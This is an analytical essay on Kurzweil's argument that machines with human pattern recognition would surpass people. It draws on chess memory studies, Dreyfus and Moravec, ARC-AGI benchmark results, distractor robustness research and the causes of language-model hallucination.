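# Pattern recognition, analytic reasoning and exact recall in machines, and whether human-level intelligence is a single threshold

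## The argument that machines need only pattern recognition to surpass people

The combination argument is a forecast about artificial intelligence. Its premises are that computers already beat people at memory, calculation and speed, and that the only major ability they lack is human pattern recognition. A machine that gained this ability would keep its older strengths, so it would be better than a person overall as soon as it matched a person at what people do best. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose teams built early machines for reading print aloud and transcribing speech, made the argument in books and essays from 1990 onwards. He did not name it, but his central sentence on the subject begins with "The combination".

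Pattern recognition here means identifying what kind of thing or situation one faces without an explicit rule that lists its features. People do it when they recognize a friend by her walk or sense that a conversation has turned hostile. Exact recall means returning stored information without error. Analytic reasoning, which includes calculation, reaches a result through explicit steps that can each be checked.

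### Why older computers had near-perfect memories

An ordinary computer in 2005 stored records and executed rules that a programmer had written. A bank's computer held a customer's balance as digits at a known place in memory, and a program that read that place got the same digits every time. To add a deposit, the circuits carried out in binary the column-by-column addition that children learn at school. To charge a fee, the program followed a rule such as "if the balance is below zero, subtract ten dollars". Exact recall and exact arithmetic required no extra work, because designers had built the machine to do them.

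The same reliance on written rules made programs weak at recognising patterns. A programmer can write a rule for an overdraft, but nobody could write down the rule by which a person tells a cat from a small dog in bad light. Some programs in 2005 learned from examples instead, including Kurzweil's speech recogniser, but each worked only in a narrow field.

In *Our Concept of Ourselves*, part of his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil wrote that the first computers had huge, almost error-free memories but almost no ability to recognise patterns or give expert judgements. By 1990, he thought, computers had improved a millionfold in speed and memory and had begun to recognise some patterns in images and sound, but they were still poor at things that children and even animals do well. In their notes on a talk Kurzweil gave in July 2006, published in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*,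 Chao and Aggarwal (2006) recorded that children still outperformed machines. They also cited a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that nobody could yet tell a machine to tie shoelaces.

### How Kurzweil put the argument

The fullest statement of this argument is a list of principles in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). Kurzweil used "the Singularity" to mean a future period in which technical change is so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Among human strengths, he listed a formidable ability to recognise patterns, which he traced to the massively parallel structure of the brain. He also listed the ability to infer principles from experience, and the ability to build mental models of the world and run "what-if" experiments on them.

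The list of machine strengths is longer. Machines recall billions of facts precisely and instantly. Once they have a skill, they can repeat it at high speed without tiring. They share knowledge far faster than people can through language, and a million machines can pool their resources by joining into one, then separate again. Signals in a machine travel at close to the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, compared with about 100 metres per second in a mammalian brain, a ratio of at least three million to one. Kurzweil concluded that human pattern recognition combined with the speed, memory, accuracy and knowledge-sharing of machines "will be formidable".

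He had used that word for the same prospect fifteen years earlier. In the *Postscript* to *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he wrote that by the time computers matched people's traditional strengths, they would also have greatly extended their own. A computer that could understand text could go on to read everything ever written. He noted, following the mathematician Norbert Wiener, that no one had mastered all of human knowledge for a couple of centuries. Even a human level of understanding, applied to all that knowledge, would therefore give a machine skills that no person has.

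Kurzweil (2001) made a sharper version of the argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, writing that once a computer reaches human level, "it will necessarily soar past it". His first reason was that machines can copy what they have learned. A person who learns French cannot transfer that knowledge to someone else, who has to learn it the same slow way. His research team had spent years training one computer to recognise continuous speech, using thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its errors, but anyone else could then download the trained patterns in seconds. He then added that computers are fast and can recall billions or trillions of facts perfectly. *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), which Kurzweil wrote for Scientific American, repeats the claim and the French example, and again gives copying as the reason.

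Copying and exact recall are different sorts of advantage, though Kurzweil lists them side by side. Anything in digital form can be copied, but only programs that store facts as records have perfect memory for them. A machine could easily be copyable without having exact recall. The speech recogniser was arguably such a machine already, since it could be copied perfectly but sometimes misidentified words.

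In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, a *Fortune* interview (O'Keefe, 2013), Kurzweil described the human advantage differently. He said that computers would already be superior if logical thinking were the essence of intelligence, and he gave people the edge in emotional intelligence, such as being funny or expressing love convincingly. He did not mention pattern recognition in that answer, but the two accounts are still close. In the same interview he described the neocortex, the part of the brain that evolved with mammals and makes up 80% of the human brain, as some 300 million small pattern recognisers, all running the same algorithm. On that theory, wit and affection would presumably be pattern recognition too, at a higher level of the hierarchy.

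### The argument as four premises

Kurzweil never numbered his steps, and the following version is tidier than any single passage of his.

1. Machines already exceed people in exact recall, calculation and speed.
2. What machines lack is broad pattern recognition.
3. Machines will acquire broad pattern recognition.
4. They will then keep their old strengths, and the old and new strengths will work together.

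The conclusion is that the first machine with human pattern recognition is above human level overall.

The inference is good if the premises are true, and it does not depend on any particular definition of intelligence. Suppose people score 100 on both pattern recognition and exact recall, and a machine scores 100 and 1,000. The machine wins under every weighting of the two abilities except one that ignores recall, where it draws. Kurzweil could therefore leave open how much each ability counts. But suppose the method that gave the machine its pattern recognition also reduced its recall to 60. The machine could then never beat a person, and would draw only if recall counted for nothing. Or suppose its recall stayed at 1,000, but there was an unlisted third ability on which people score 100 and the machine 20. Whether the machine surpassed a person would then depend on how much each ability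 counts, which the argument does not settle. The inference therefore needs premise 2, that the list of abilities is complete, and premise 4, that the machine keeps its old scores.

Kurzweil's argument is also in tension with a single date for human-level intelligence, because it treats abilities as separable, so that an engineer can add one to a machine without disturbing the rest. Separate abilities would normally reach human level on separate dates. Electronic computers passed people at arithmetic in the 1940s, and a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, five years after he had scorned the state of computer chess. On this account, there is a single decisive moment only because machines passed people at the other abilities long ago and only pattern recognition is left. The first human-level machine would therefore be superhuman at many things from the start. Pattern recognition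 would also have to be a narrow ability. If it is instead a bundle of skills, such as recognizing faces, understanding speech, getting jokes and tying shoelaces, machines may reach human level at them over a period of decades.

Kurzweil wrote in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* that computers would reach human levels gradually and that "no bell will ring when it happens". The same book contains two mock news reports of a program passing the Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. Minsky praises the achievement in the first report and lists the experiment's faults in the second, which Kurzweil, in *Passing the Turing Test*, thought far more likely. Kurzweil distinguished four levels of success: narrow programs that arguably match people in one field; machines that clearly match or beat people in a wide variety of tasks; a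 single system that arguably passes the full test; and a pass that no reasonable person disputes. He predicted the fourth would come between 2020 and 2070, and by 2005 he had narrowed this to the end of the 2020s.

Kurzweil therefore expected machines to approach human level gradually, and people to disagree about whether one had reached it. But he thought that a machine at human level would already have surpassed people. He also distinguished this moment from the Singularity. AI Impacts notes in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the 2005 book's forecasts, that he did not count the early 2030s as a singularity because events by then would not yet amount to a profound enough expansion of intelligence. He reserved the word for the 2040s, when he expected the computing capacity built each year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.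 That later growth depends on separate arguments about cheaper computing and machines that redesign themselves, and someone could accept the combination argument while rejecting both.

### What a language model does

Kurzweil's article in Scientific American describes three ways to produce the software of intelligence: programming the rules by hand, letting self-organising methods such as neural networks learn patterns gradually, and reverse-engineering the brain. He expected reverse-engineering to eventually supply the pattern recognition that machines lacked, but self-organising methods did the most to broaden it.

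A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. During training, a procedure compares each output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough examples, the network can label pictures or transcribe speech, although nobody has written rules for doing either.

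A language model is a large neural network trained to predict text. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training then applies a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Reducing this penalty over trillions of tokens produces weights that reflect grammar, many facts, and much about how situations tend to unfold. The model can reproduce some passages that occurred often in its training text, but no place in the network holds a given page the way a place in the bank's computer held a balance.

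After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on examples of instructions carried out well and on problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations to solve or code that has to pass tests. The model writes out many attempts at these problems, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the kinds of steps that led to right answers more likely. The model thereby learns to do analytic reasoning by writing out the steps.

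In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the instructions, any documents the user supplied, the exchange so far and the model's own output. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token unless something puts it back. Putting it back is one job of the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools such as a calculator or a search engine, manages its memory and passes on its actions.

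Kurzweil came close to forecasting part of this. In the 2001 essay he expected that by the second decade of the century engineers would have trained systems combining neural networks with other methods to read on their own, and would then have them read all of the world's literature. He assumed that a machine that had read everything would also have an exact record of it. A language model runs on chips that reliably multiply billions of numbers a second, but it can still get a long multiplication wrong, because the chips' arithmetic is used to compute the network and is not a skill the network has.

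### What would refute each premise

All four premises are empirical, but some are easier to test than others. Premise 1 was plainly true of the computers of 2005 in recall and calculation, as any database or pocket calculator confirms. This evidence supports the argument only if the same machine that recalls and calculates also comes to recognise patterns. A leading pattern-recognition system that remembers or calculates worse than a person would therefore count against premise 1 in the form the argument requires.

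The ratio of three million to one compares how fast signals travel, and is a poor measure of how soon a machine finishes a task. In 2001, Kurzweil credited the brain with 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections for each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, or 20 million billion calculations per second in all. IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer, then under construction, was to reach one twentieth of that. He estimated that the brain's parts were about ten million times slower than a computer's, but the brain as a whole was still ahead because so many of its parts work at once. Speed should be measured by the time a machine takes to complete a whole task at the same quality as a person.

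A machine would refute premise 2 if it had broad pattern recognition but still failed at things most people can do because it lacked some other ability. Kurzweil's own lists include several candidates for that ability, among them mental models, common sense and fine motor skill. Calling every remaining human advantage "pattern recognition" would make the premise true by definition, and therefore impossible to refute and useless for predicting when machines will catch up. The premise has content only if the term has a fixed meaning that excludes some abilities.

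Premise 3 is a forecast, and without a date no failure could refute it. In 2005 Kurzweil expected working software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, partly because researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. If brain modelling fell behind that schedule, the premise could still come true by another route. The usual evidence for it comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A benchmark might consist of 1,000 photographs or exam questions with an answer key, and researchers compare the percentage a machine gets right with the percentage people get right. The score is much better evidence of a machine's ability on those tasks than of the breadth of its pattern recognition. It can also be misleading if the questions and answers were in the training text. Showing that machines have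 *broad* pattern recognition therefore takes many benchmarks, preferably with material the machines cannot have been trained on.

Premise 4 makes two claims, and either can fail alone. A system that gained pattern recognition but lost exactness would refute the first, that machines keep their old strengths. Engineers could reply by connecting that system to a calculator and a database, but the second claim would then hold only if the joined system used the right tool at the right time and acted correctly on the results. Kurzweil's word "necessarily" is very nearly justified by logic for copying, but for recall and arithmetic the outcome depends on how engineers build the machine.

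In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a truly intelligent machine might be unable to do fast, accurate arithmetic, because the concepts the numbers called up would distract and confuse it. Kurzweil mentioned this objection in a parenthesis in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and called it dubious. He gave no reason there, and no machine existed at the time on which to test it.

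## Pattern recognition: what it is and how broadly machines now have it

In premises 2 and 3, "pattern recognition" covers at least three abilities. Classification means sorting an input into an existing category, as when a dermatologist or a program labels a photograph of a mole benign or malignant. Expert recognition means seeing quickly what matters in a complicated situation and what to do about it. Rule induction means working out a rule from a handful of examples, then applying it to a new case. Machines acquired these abilities years apart, and a program can be very good at classification and useless at rule induction. One name seems enough because people move between the three so easily.

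### What a chess master sees

Much of what psychologists know about expert recognition comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players think, and found that masters consider about as many moves, perhaps fewer, but better ones. The large difference was in memory. A master could look at a position for five seconds and rebuild it almost perfectly.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with three players: a master, a good amateur (a "Class A" player) and a beginner. They took twenty positions from published games, half of them from the middle of a game, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. They made eight more by randomly rearranging the pieces from real positions. Each player looked at a position for five seconds before a partition hid it, then placed as many pieces as he could remember on an empty board.

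On real middle-game positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. On the random boards, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master was not simply recalling games he knew. He recognised four of nine other positions taken from a book of puzzles, but remembered those four hardly better than the other five (83% of the pieces against 79%).

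Chase and Simon's explanation is that everyone's short-term memory holds only about five items, but an item can be a familiar cluster of pieces. A master who sees five clusters of four or five pieces each can therefore remember more than twenty pieces. A random board has few familiar clusters, so he has to remember most pieces individually. A common estimate is that masters know some 50,000 clusters. Masters also remember a position less well when it is mirrored, which suggests that the clusters are tied to particular squares.

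Three players is a very small sample, and one of the results was not quite right. Later experiments, taken together, found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, probably because a few familiar clusters turn up by chance. But the main finding has held up well. A master recognizes positions by drawing on a large store of chess patterns built up over years of practice, and this skill would not help him read an X-ray.

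Human pattern recognition is broad in the sense that most people could build an expert's store of patterns in almost any field they chose, though no one has such a store in every field. Premise 3 could therefore come true if a machine had ready-made stores in very many fields, or if it could build a new store from as little experience as a person needs. The combination argument arguably requires only the ready-made stores, as long as they cover most of what people do. To cope with fields that nobody prepared it for, the machine would also need to be able to build new ones.

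### Dreyfus and Moravec

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made expert recognition central to his long attack on artificial intelligence, which began with *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, uses the example of learning to drive. A beginner follows rules, such as changing gear at a set speed. With experience he starts to take account of the sound of the engine and the slope of the road, and eventually he changes gear without thinking. If asked for his rules, he will recite the ones he learned as a beginner, because he has no others. A programmer who interviews experts and codes their answers will therefore get a program that performs like a competent novice.

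Dreyfus also thought that rules could never be enough on their own, because somebody has to judge when a rule applies. If a second rule settles that, somebody has to judge when the second rule applies, and so on without end. People escape this regress because they are already in a situation where some things stand out as relevant. Dreyfus attributed this to their having bodies, needs and a human upbringing.

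Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, came to a related view from practice. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, because animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and natural selection has greatly refined those abilities. Abstract reasoning, he argued, is recent and people are not very good at it, so it seems hard only because it takes us effort.

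Moravec's observation supports premise 2 for the computers of the 1980s, which were weak at perception. But it concerns movement as well as perception, and "pattern recognition" does not obviously include moving a hand. Unlike Dreyfus, Moravec expected much faster computers to overcome the difficulty.

### How a network acquires a pattern from examples

A network with a single unit can show how examples replace written rules. Suppose it has to judge whether a mole is malignant from two numbers. The first is 1 if the mole has a ragged border and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the photograph contains a ruler and 0 otherwise. The unit computes the weighted sum of the two numbers, z, and converts it into a probability of malignancy using the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Both weights start at 0, so every mole initially gets a probability of 0.5.

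The first training photograph shows a ruler beside a malignant mole with a ragged border. The right answer is 1 and the unit gives 0.5, so the error is 0.5. For each weight, the training procedure multiplies the error by that weight's input and adds the result to the weight, which brings both weights to 0.5. A second photograph like the first gets a probability of 0.73, so the error is 0.27 and both weights rise to 0.77. A third would get 0.82, so the unit is learning to spot malignant moles.

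It has also wrongly learned to treat a ruler as a sign of malignancy, because the irregular border and the ruler appeared together in both examples. A harmless mole with a smooth border now gets a probability of 0.68 if there is a ruler beside it. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a real network that classified skin lesions very accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if a ruler was in the picture, since rulers had often appeared beside the malignant ones in its training images. The usual fix is to train on more varied examples. If the toy unit is trained on a benign, smooth-bordered mole beside a ruler, the error is −0.68 and the ruler's weight drops to 0.09, while the border's weight doesn't change.

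A real network's inputs are the brightness values of thousands of pixels, not features such as "border" or "ruler". Its units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one below. A procedure called back-propagation starts from the error at the top and computes, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed to it. In networks for images, the lower layers typically learn to respond to edges and patches of colour, and the higher layers to combinations of these, such as fur or an ear, without the programmer specifying any of them.

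This answers Dreyfus's argument about rules. The computer does follow rules of arithmetic, but his argument concerned rules about the subject matter, and the network has no list of those. It resembles his expert driver, who learned from cases and cannot say what he knows. Dreyfus took networks much more seriously than the earlier programs, but when he reissued his first book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he raised a different objection to them. Any set of examples fits many generalisations, and he doubted that a network would arrive at the one people find natural unless it shared their needs and had a body like theirs. The ruler illustrates this problem. Showing that networks can learn from examples does not refute this objection, which is about how they generalise from those examples.

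### Chollet's distinction between skill and learning

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, made a similar criticism of the usual tests of machines in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill at chess is a reasonable sign of general intelligence in people, because a person must have learned the game in a limited time, with abilities that would have served for other things too. It isn't such a sign in a chess program because, as Chollet put it, unlimited training data or built-in knowledge lets engineers "buy" as much skill as they like at a given task.

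Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For each of a range of tasks, his formal measure weighs how far the system had to generalise beyond what it had encountered against the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. It then averages the results over the tasks. If two systems become equally good at a task, the one that needed fewer examples is more intelligent. On this definition, a language model that has read millions of legal documents may have great legal skill and still be a poor learner.

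To measure the difference, he made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one should not help much with the next. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids, typically three, where an unknown rule has turned the left grid into the right one. The solver then gets a new left grid and has two attempts at producing the matching right grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The puzzles assume only what small children know, such as how to count and that touching cells of the same colour form an object.

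A puzzle in this style might begin with a pair of grids. The left grid is black with three blue shapes, of one, two and four cells. The right grid is the same except that the four-cell shape is red. That shape is the largest and the furthest to the left, and it touches the edge of the grid, so at least three rules are possible. In the second pair, which has shapes of three and five cells, the five-cell shape turns red. It is on the right, touching the edge, which rules out "furthest to the left". In the third pair, which has shapes of two, three and six cells, the six-cell shape turns red. It is in the middle, away from any edge, which leaves only "paint the largest shape red". The test grid has shapes of one, three, four and seven cells, and the solver has to return the whole grid with the seven-cell shape in red and every other cell unchanged.

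Infinitely many rules fit all three pairs. One is "paint a shape red if it has four, five or six cells", which people hardly ever think of and which gives the wrong answer on the test grid. A solver that does well on these puzzles must usually prefer the generalisations that people prefer, which is close to what Dreyfus doubted a network could do.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

For five years, language models barely improved on ARC-AGI-1. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, scored 75.7%. In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the same format but used more complex rules, and the reasoning models of the time scored in single digits on it.

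The following scores are all ARC Prize's own. The 2025 scores come from the report by Chollet and colleagues, and the 2026 scores come from *Results*, ARC Prize's running table.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | – | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
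| October 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 22.7% | 1.9% |
| October 2026 | Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Developers also publish their own scores. ARC Prize cautions that these often come from a different selection of puzzles or a different way of prompting, so they are not directly comparable with the scores it verifies. Poetiq, for instance, reported that its harness did about as well with Claude Opus 4.5 as with Gemini 3 Pro, at roughly twice the cost. In its report, ARC Prize attributes this claim to Poetiq and confirms only the Gemini result.

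Ten models in ARC Prize's table have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Different models would not normally all get the same score, so the last few puzzles may well be faulty or ambiguous, and the test is no longer useful for comparing the best models. "Machines" is also too broad a word here, since Nemotron 3.5 and Beam 1.0 appeared in the same month as much stronger models, and Beam's score fell by two thirds when the rules became more complex.

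The percentages make the comparison with people look more exact than it is. Two people tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%, so the best models are level with them or very slightly ahead, although the models took a different set. For ARC-AGI-2, the usual human figure of 100% means that at least two of the people who tried each puzzle succeeded. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, points out that success on part of a puzzle was enough, and that no individual is known to have scored 100% on the set that the models take. A model that scores 95.8% is therefore probably well above a typical person.

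Within a single puzzle, these scores show efficient learning in Chollet's sense, since three examples are very little experience. But the scores also depend on what the models knew beforehand. ARC Prize gives them each grid as rows of digits, with no mention of colours, but Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 magenta, which is the colour code ARC uses. The model must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training. The researchers concluded that models can now overfit even to puzzles they have never seen, if the public ones are similar enough, but they could not tell how much this raises the scores.

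CompressARC, a much smaller program by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, shows that some rule induction is possible with practically no prior experience. It has 76,000 weights and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and fits them to that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2, far below the scores of the large models.

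ARC scores need two further qualifications. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems of similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, so similar scores can hide large differences in the resources used. *PotARCin* (2026) raises the question of whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it could reuse in closely related tasks. A child who has understood "paint the largest shape red" could also draw a new example or spot a wrong one, abilities that an ARC score does not measure.

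Even allowing generously for prior exposure, I think the rise from single digits to 95.8% in about twenty months is too large for leaked puzzles to explain. GPT-6.2 also has a full score on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor with a quite different format.

### Small changes that cause failures

Mitchell objects in The Yale Review that scores like these measure accuracy but not robustness. A person who can solve a problem can nearly always solve it again when it is reworded. She argues that AI systems perform very well until they unexpectedly fail, and that their errors are unlike human ones. Her explanation, which is close to Dreyfus's, is that people explore the world with their bodies and care about the results, while a language model learned by predicting text.

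Her main example comes from researchers at Apple, who in 2024 added irrelevant clauses to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a solver that subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185. All the models Apple tested did worse with such clauses, some by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were matching familiar patterns of words rather than reasoning.

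Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, examined a model's internals to see where it goes wrong. They rebuilt the Apple test, whose problems were never released, and ran it mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer Meta model from 2024. At each layer they trained a simple detector to read particular information from the network's internal numbers. The detectors could identify the names and things in the story up to layer 22, but did no better than chance after that. The quantities became readable at the answer position around layer 40, and the result by layer 80. Qu and Gomes also swapped internal numbers between problems that differed by one step, and found that between layers 22 and 36 the model determines which operations to perform.

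The irrelevant clause causes errors in that planning stage. When Qu and Gomes strengthened a few of the components that counteract the wrong plan, the model solved about half of the problems the clause had made it miss. Their result suggests that the Apple conclusion is too simple. The model does more than match words, because it reduces a story to its structure before calculating, but it is bad at selecting what belongs in that structure.

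Newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant details. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) inserted irrelevant but plausible sentences into the 100 problems Apple had started from. GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, fell from 0.89 to 0.68 on an accuracy measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. Two models from 2025 barely changed, with o4-mini going from 0.98 to 0.97 and Gemini 2.5 Flash staying at about 0.94. In *BanglaMATH*, however, the same Gemini model lost about 20% of its accuracy when school problems in Bangla contained two distracting details. The two studies used different distractions as well as different languages, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the improvement is weaker in languages with less training text.

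Neither test included a model from 2026, but those models presumably also ignore most stray clauses in English, since good models from 2025 already did. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) provides the nearest direct evidence. It put competition problems into 13 distorted forms. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while Claude Opus 4.6, a model of similar standing, lost 52%. Some of these distortions would trouble a person too, but the models' ordinary scores gave no reason to expect such different losses.

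Golsefid also found a failure that persisted in the stronger models. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, such as a box holding a negative number of apples, the three commercial models correctly objected only 7 to 8% of the time. Otherwise they did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi4-mini, a small model that was by far the worst at ordinary problems, objected 47% of the time. A model can evidently be good at recognising what kind of sum a problem calls for without habitually checking whether the problem makes sense.

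### Robots

Every test so far gives the model text or images, and none of them measures the physical skills of Moravec's one-year-old. Handling objects requires control of force and timing as well as perception, and a mistake can break something. Training data is also harder to get, because the internet is full of text but has no comparable record of what a hand feels while folding a shirt. Companies therefore have to collect much of their data by operating robots.

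Networks have nevertheless made robots less narrow. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot running its π0.5 model had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it did not always succeed at the first attempt. This is evidence of breadth, since older robots generally needed a layout they knew. But it is a developer's demonstration from more than a year ago, so it is a poor guide to the robots of late 2026 and does not show that they match people.

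### Premises 2 and 3, domain by domain

Premise 3 has come true for the classification of images, speech and text. Networks match people on many standard tests. The remaining problem is that a high score does not guarantee that a network uses the features a person would (the ruler problem).

The premise holds for expert recognition in many fields with a large written record, but the evidence is weaker. Developers have claimed that their models approach the work of industry experts or diagnose better than most doctors. Mitchell replies that such comparisons come from benchmarks rather than long observation in real settings, which seems right. This is a reason to be uncertain about how broad the ability is, but not to think it is absent.

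Opinion has had to change most on rule induction. In early 2025, people could do ARC-AGI-2 easily and machines could not. The leading models now can, though it is unknown how much of their success comes from familiarity with the format. Premise 3 remains unproven for handling and movement.

Premise 2, that broad pattern recognition was the one major thing machines lacked, is less well supported. Skilled movement is a second, unless pattern recognition is defined broadly enough to include it. The impossible-premise results suggest another, at least in the models of 2025, which could recognise a problem's type and solve it but seldom noticed when it had no answer. The weakest of Golsefid's four models was the best at noticing this, so the two abilities do not rise together. A defender of Kurzweil could still call such noticing a kind of pattern recognition, but a forecast that treated the two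 as one ability would have got the order wrong.

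## Exact recall and the kinds of memory

According to Premise 1, machines have better memories than people. For the computers of 2005, the kind of memory hardly mattered to this claim, but language models are far better than people at some kinds and far worse at others.

Working memory holds what a person is using at the moment, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. Long-term storage keeps new information for later, and retrieval brings it back. Storage and retrieval can fail separately. If a man cannot think of an actor's name but recognises it as soon as his wife says it, he has stored the name but failed to retrieve it. Psychologists also distinguish memory for facts and events, which people can usually put into words, from memory for skills such as riding a bicycle, which they mostly cannot.

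### Where machines keep information

| Store | Nearest human equivalent | How new information gets in | Lasts beyond the session | Exactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Written records | A program writes it | Yes | Exact |
| A model's weights | Long-term memory for facts and skills | Further training | Yes | Exact only for some much-repeated passages |
| Context window | Working memory | Someone puts text into it | No | Usually exact, less so in very long texts |
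| Search tool | A library | Someone publishes or files a document | Yes | The document is exact, but the model may misuse it |

A database stores only facts, and a separate program supplies the skill of using them. A model stores both facts and skills in the same weights. The weights that make "Paris" likely after "the capital of France is" also help the model conjugate French verbs, and no single weight holds either ability.

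The context window is the closest thing a model has to working memory, but it is much larger. Chase and Simon put human short-term memory at about five familiar clusters. The largest context windows hold around a million tokens, or roughly 700,000 words of English.

### One fact by several routes

Suppose the invented town of Ellenby opened its public library in 1911, and two web pages mention this. A program that looks up Ellenby in a database of public buildings reads the digits 1911 from the disk. If the database has no row for Ellenby, the program returns nothing.

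A language model trained on the two pages has no such row. Training on each page shifted the model's weights slightly, making "1911" more likely after those words. Billions of other examples shifted the same weights, including many about other small-town libraries that opened in the early twentieth century. When a user asks for the year, the model might give 1911 a probability of 0.3, 1908 a probability of 0.2 and 1912 a probability of 0.15, with the rest spread over other years. If the software picks a year at random according to those probabilities, the user gets the right year three times in ten. The model reconstructs its answer from what its weights retain about Ellenby and the general pattern of when such libraries opened.

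The sentence will be equally fluent whichever year the software gives. A network also has no equivalent of the missing row, so unless training has made "I don't know" a likely reply, it will also give a year when asked about a library that never existed.

Suppose the user pastes one of the web pages into the context window. The network can copy the year from it using attention, which calculates how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Each earlier token gets a relevance score s, and its share is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the earlier tokens. If "1911" has a score of 6 and ten other tokens have a score of 1, "1911" gets 94% and is easy to copy. With 1,000 such tokens, its share drops to 13%. A better-trained network might give "1911" a score of 12, raising its share to 98%. Real models do many such calculations in every layer, so the effect is less simple, but this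 is roughly why long texts can impair recall and why training can restore it.

When a model uses search, it writes a query, the harness sends the query to a search engine, and the returned text goes into the context window, where the model can copy from it. Search can supply facts that are too new or too obscure to be in the weights. But perfect copying won't help if the model answers without searching or the engine returns a page about a different Ellenby.

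### Fabricated answers

Researchers call false statements of this kind hallucinations. They are failures of recall, and the usual way of grading answers encourages them. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, pointed out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 0.3 chance of being right then averages 0.3 points, while declining to answer earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and declining would be better. They also argued that a model trained only to predict text cannot avoid errors on arbitrary facts that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

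Models from late 2025 differed widely in how often they guessed. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results from a test of factual knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 54% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 43% right and had a rate of 58%. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. Gemini therefore gave more false answers than Claude as well as more correct ones, with false answers to about 40% of all the questions compared with about 33% for Claude. Gemini declined to answer about 6%, and Claude declined 24%.

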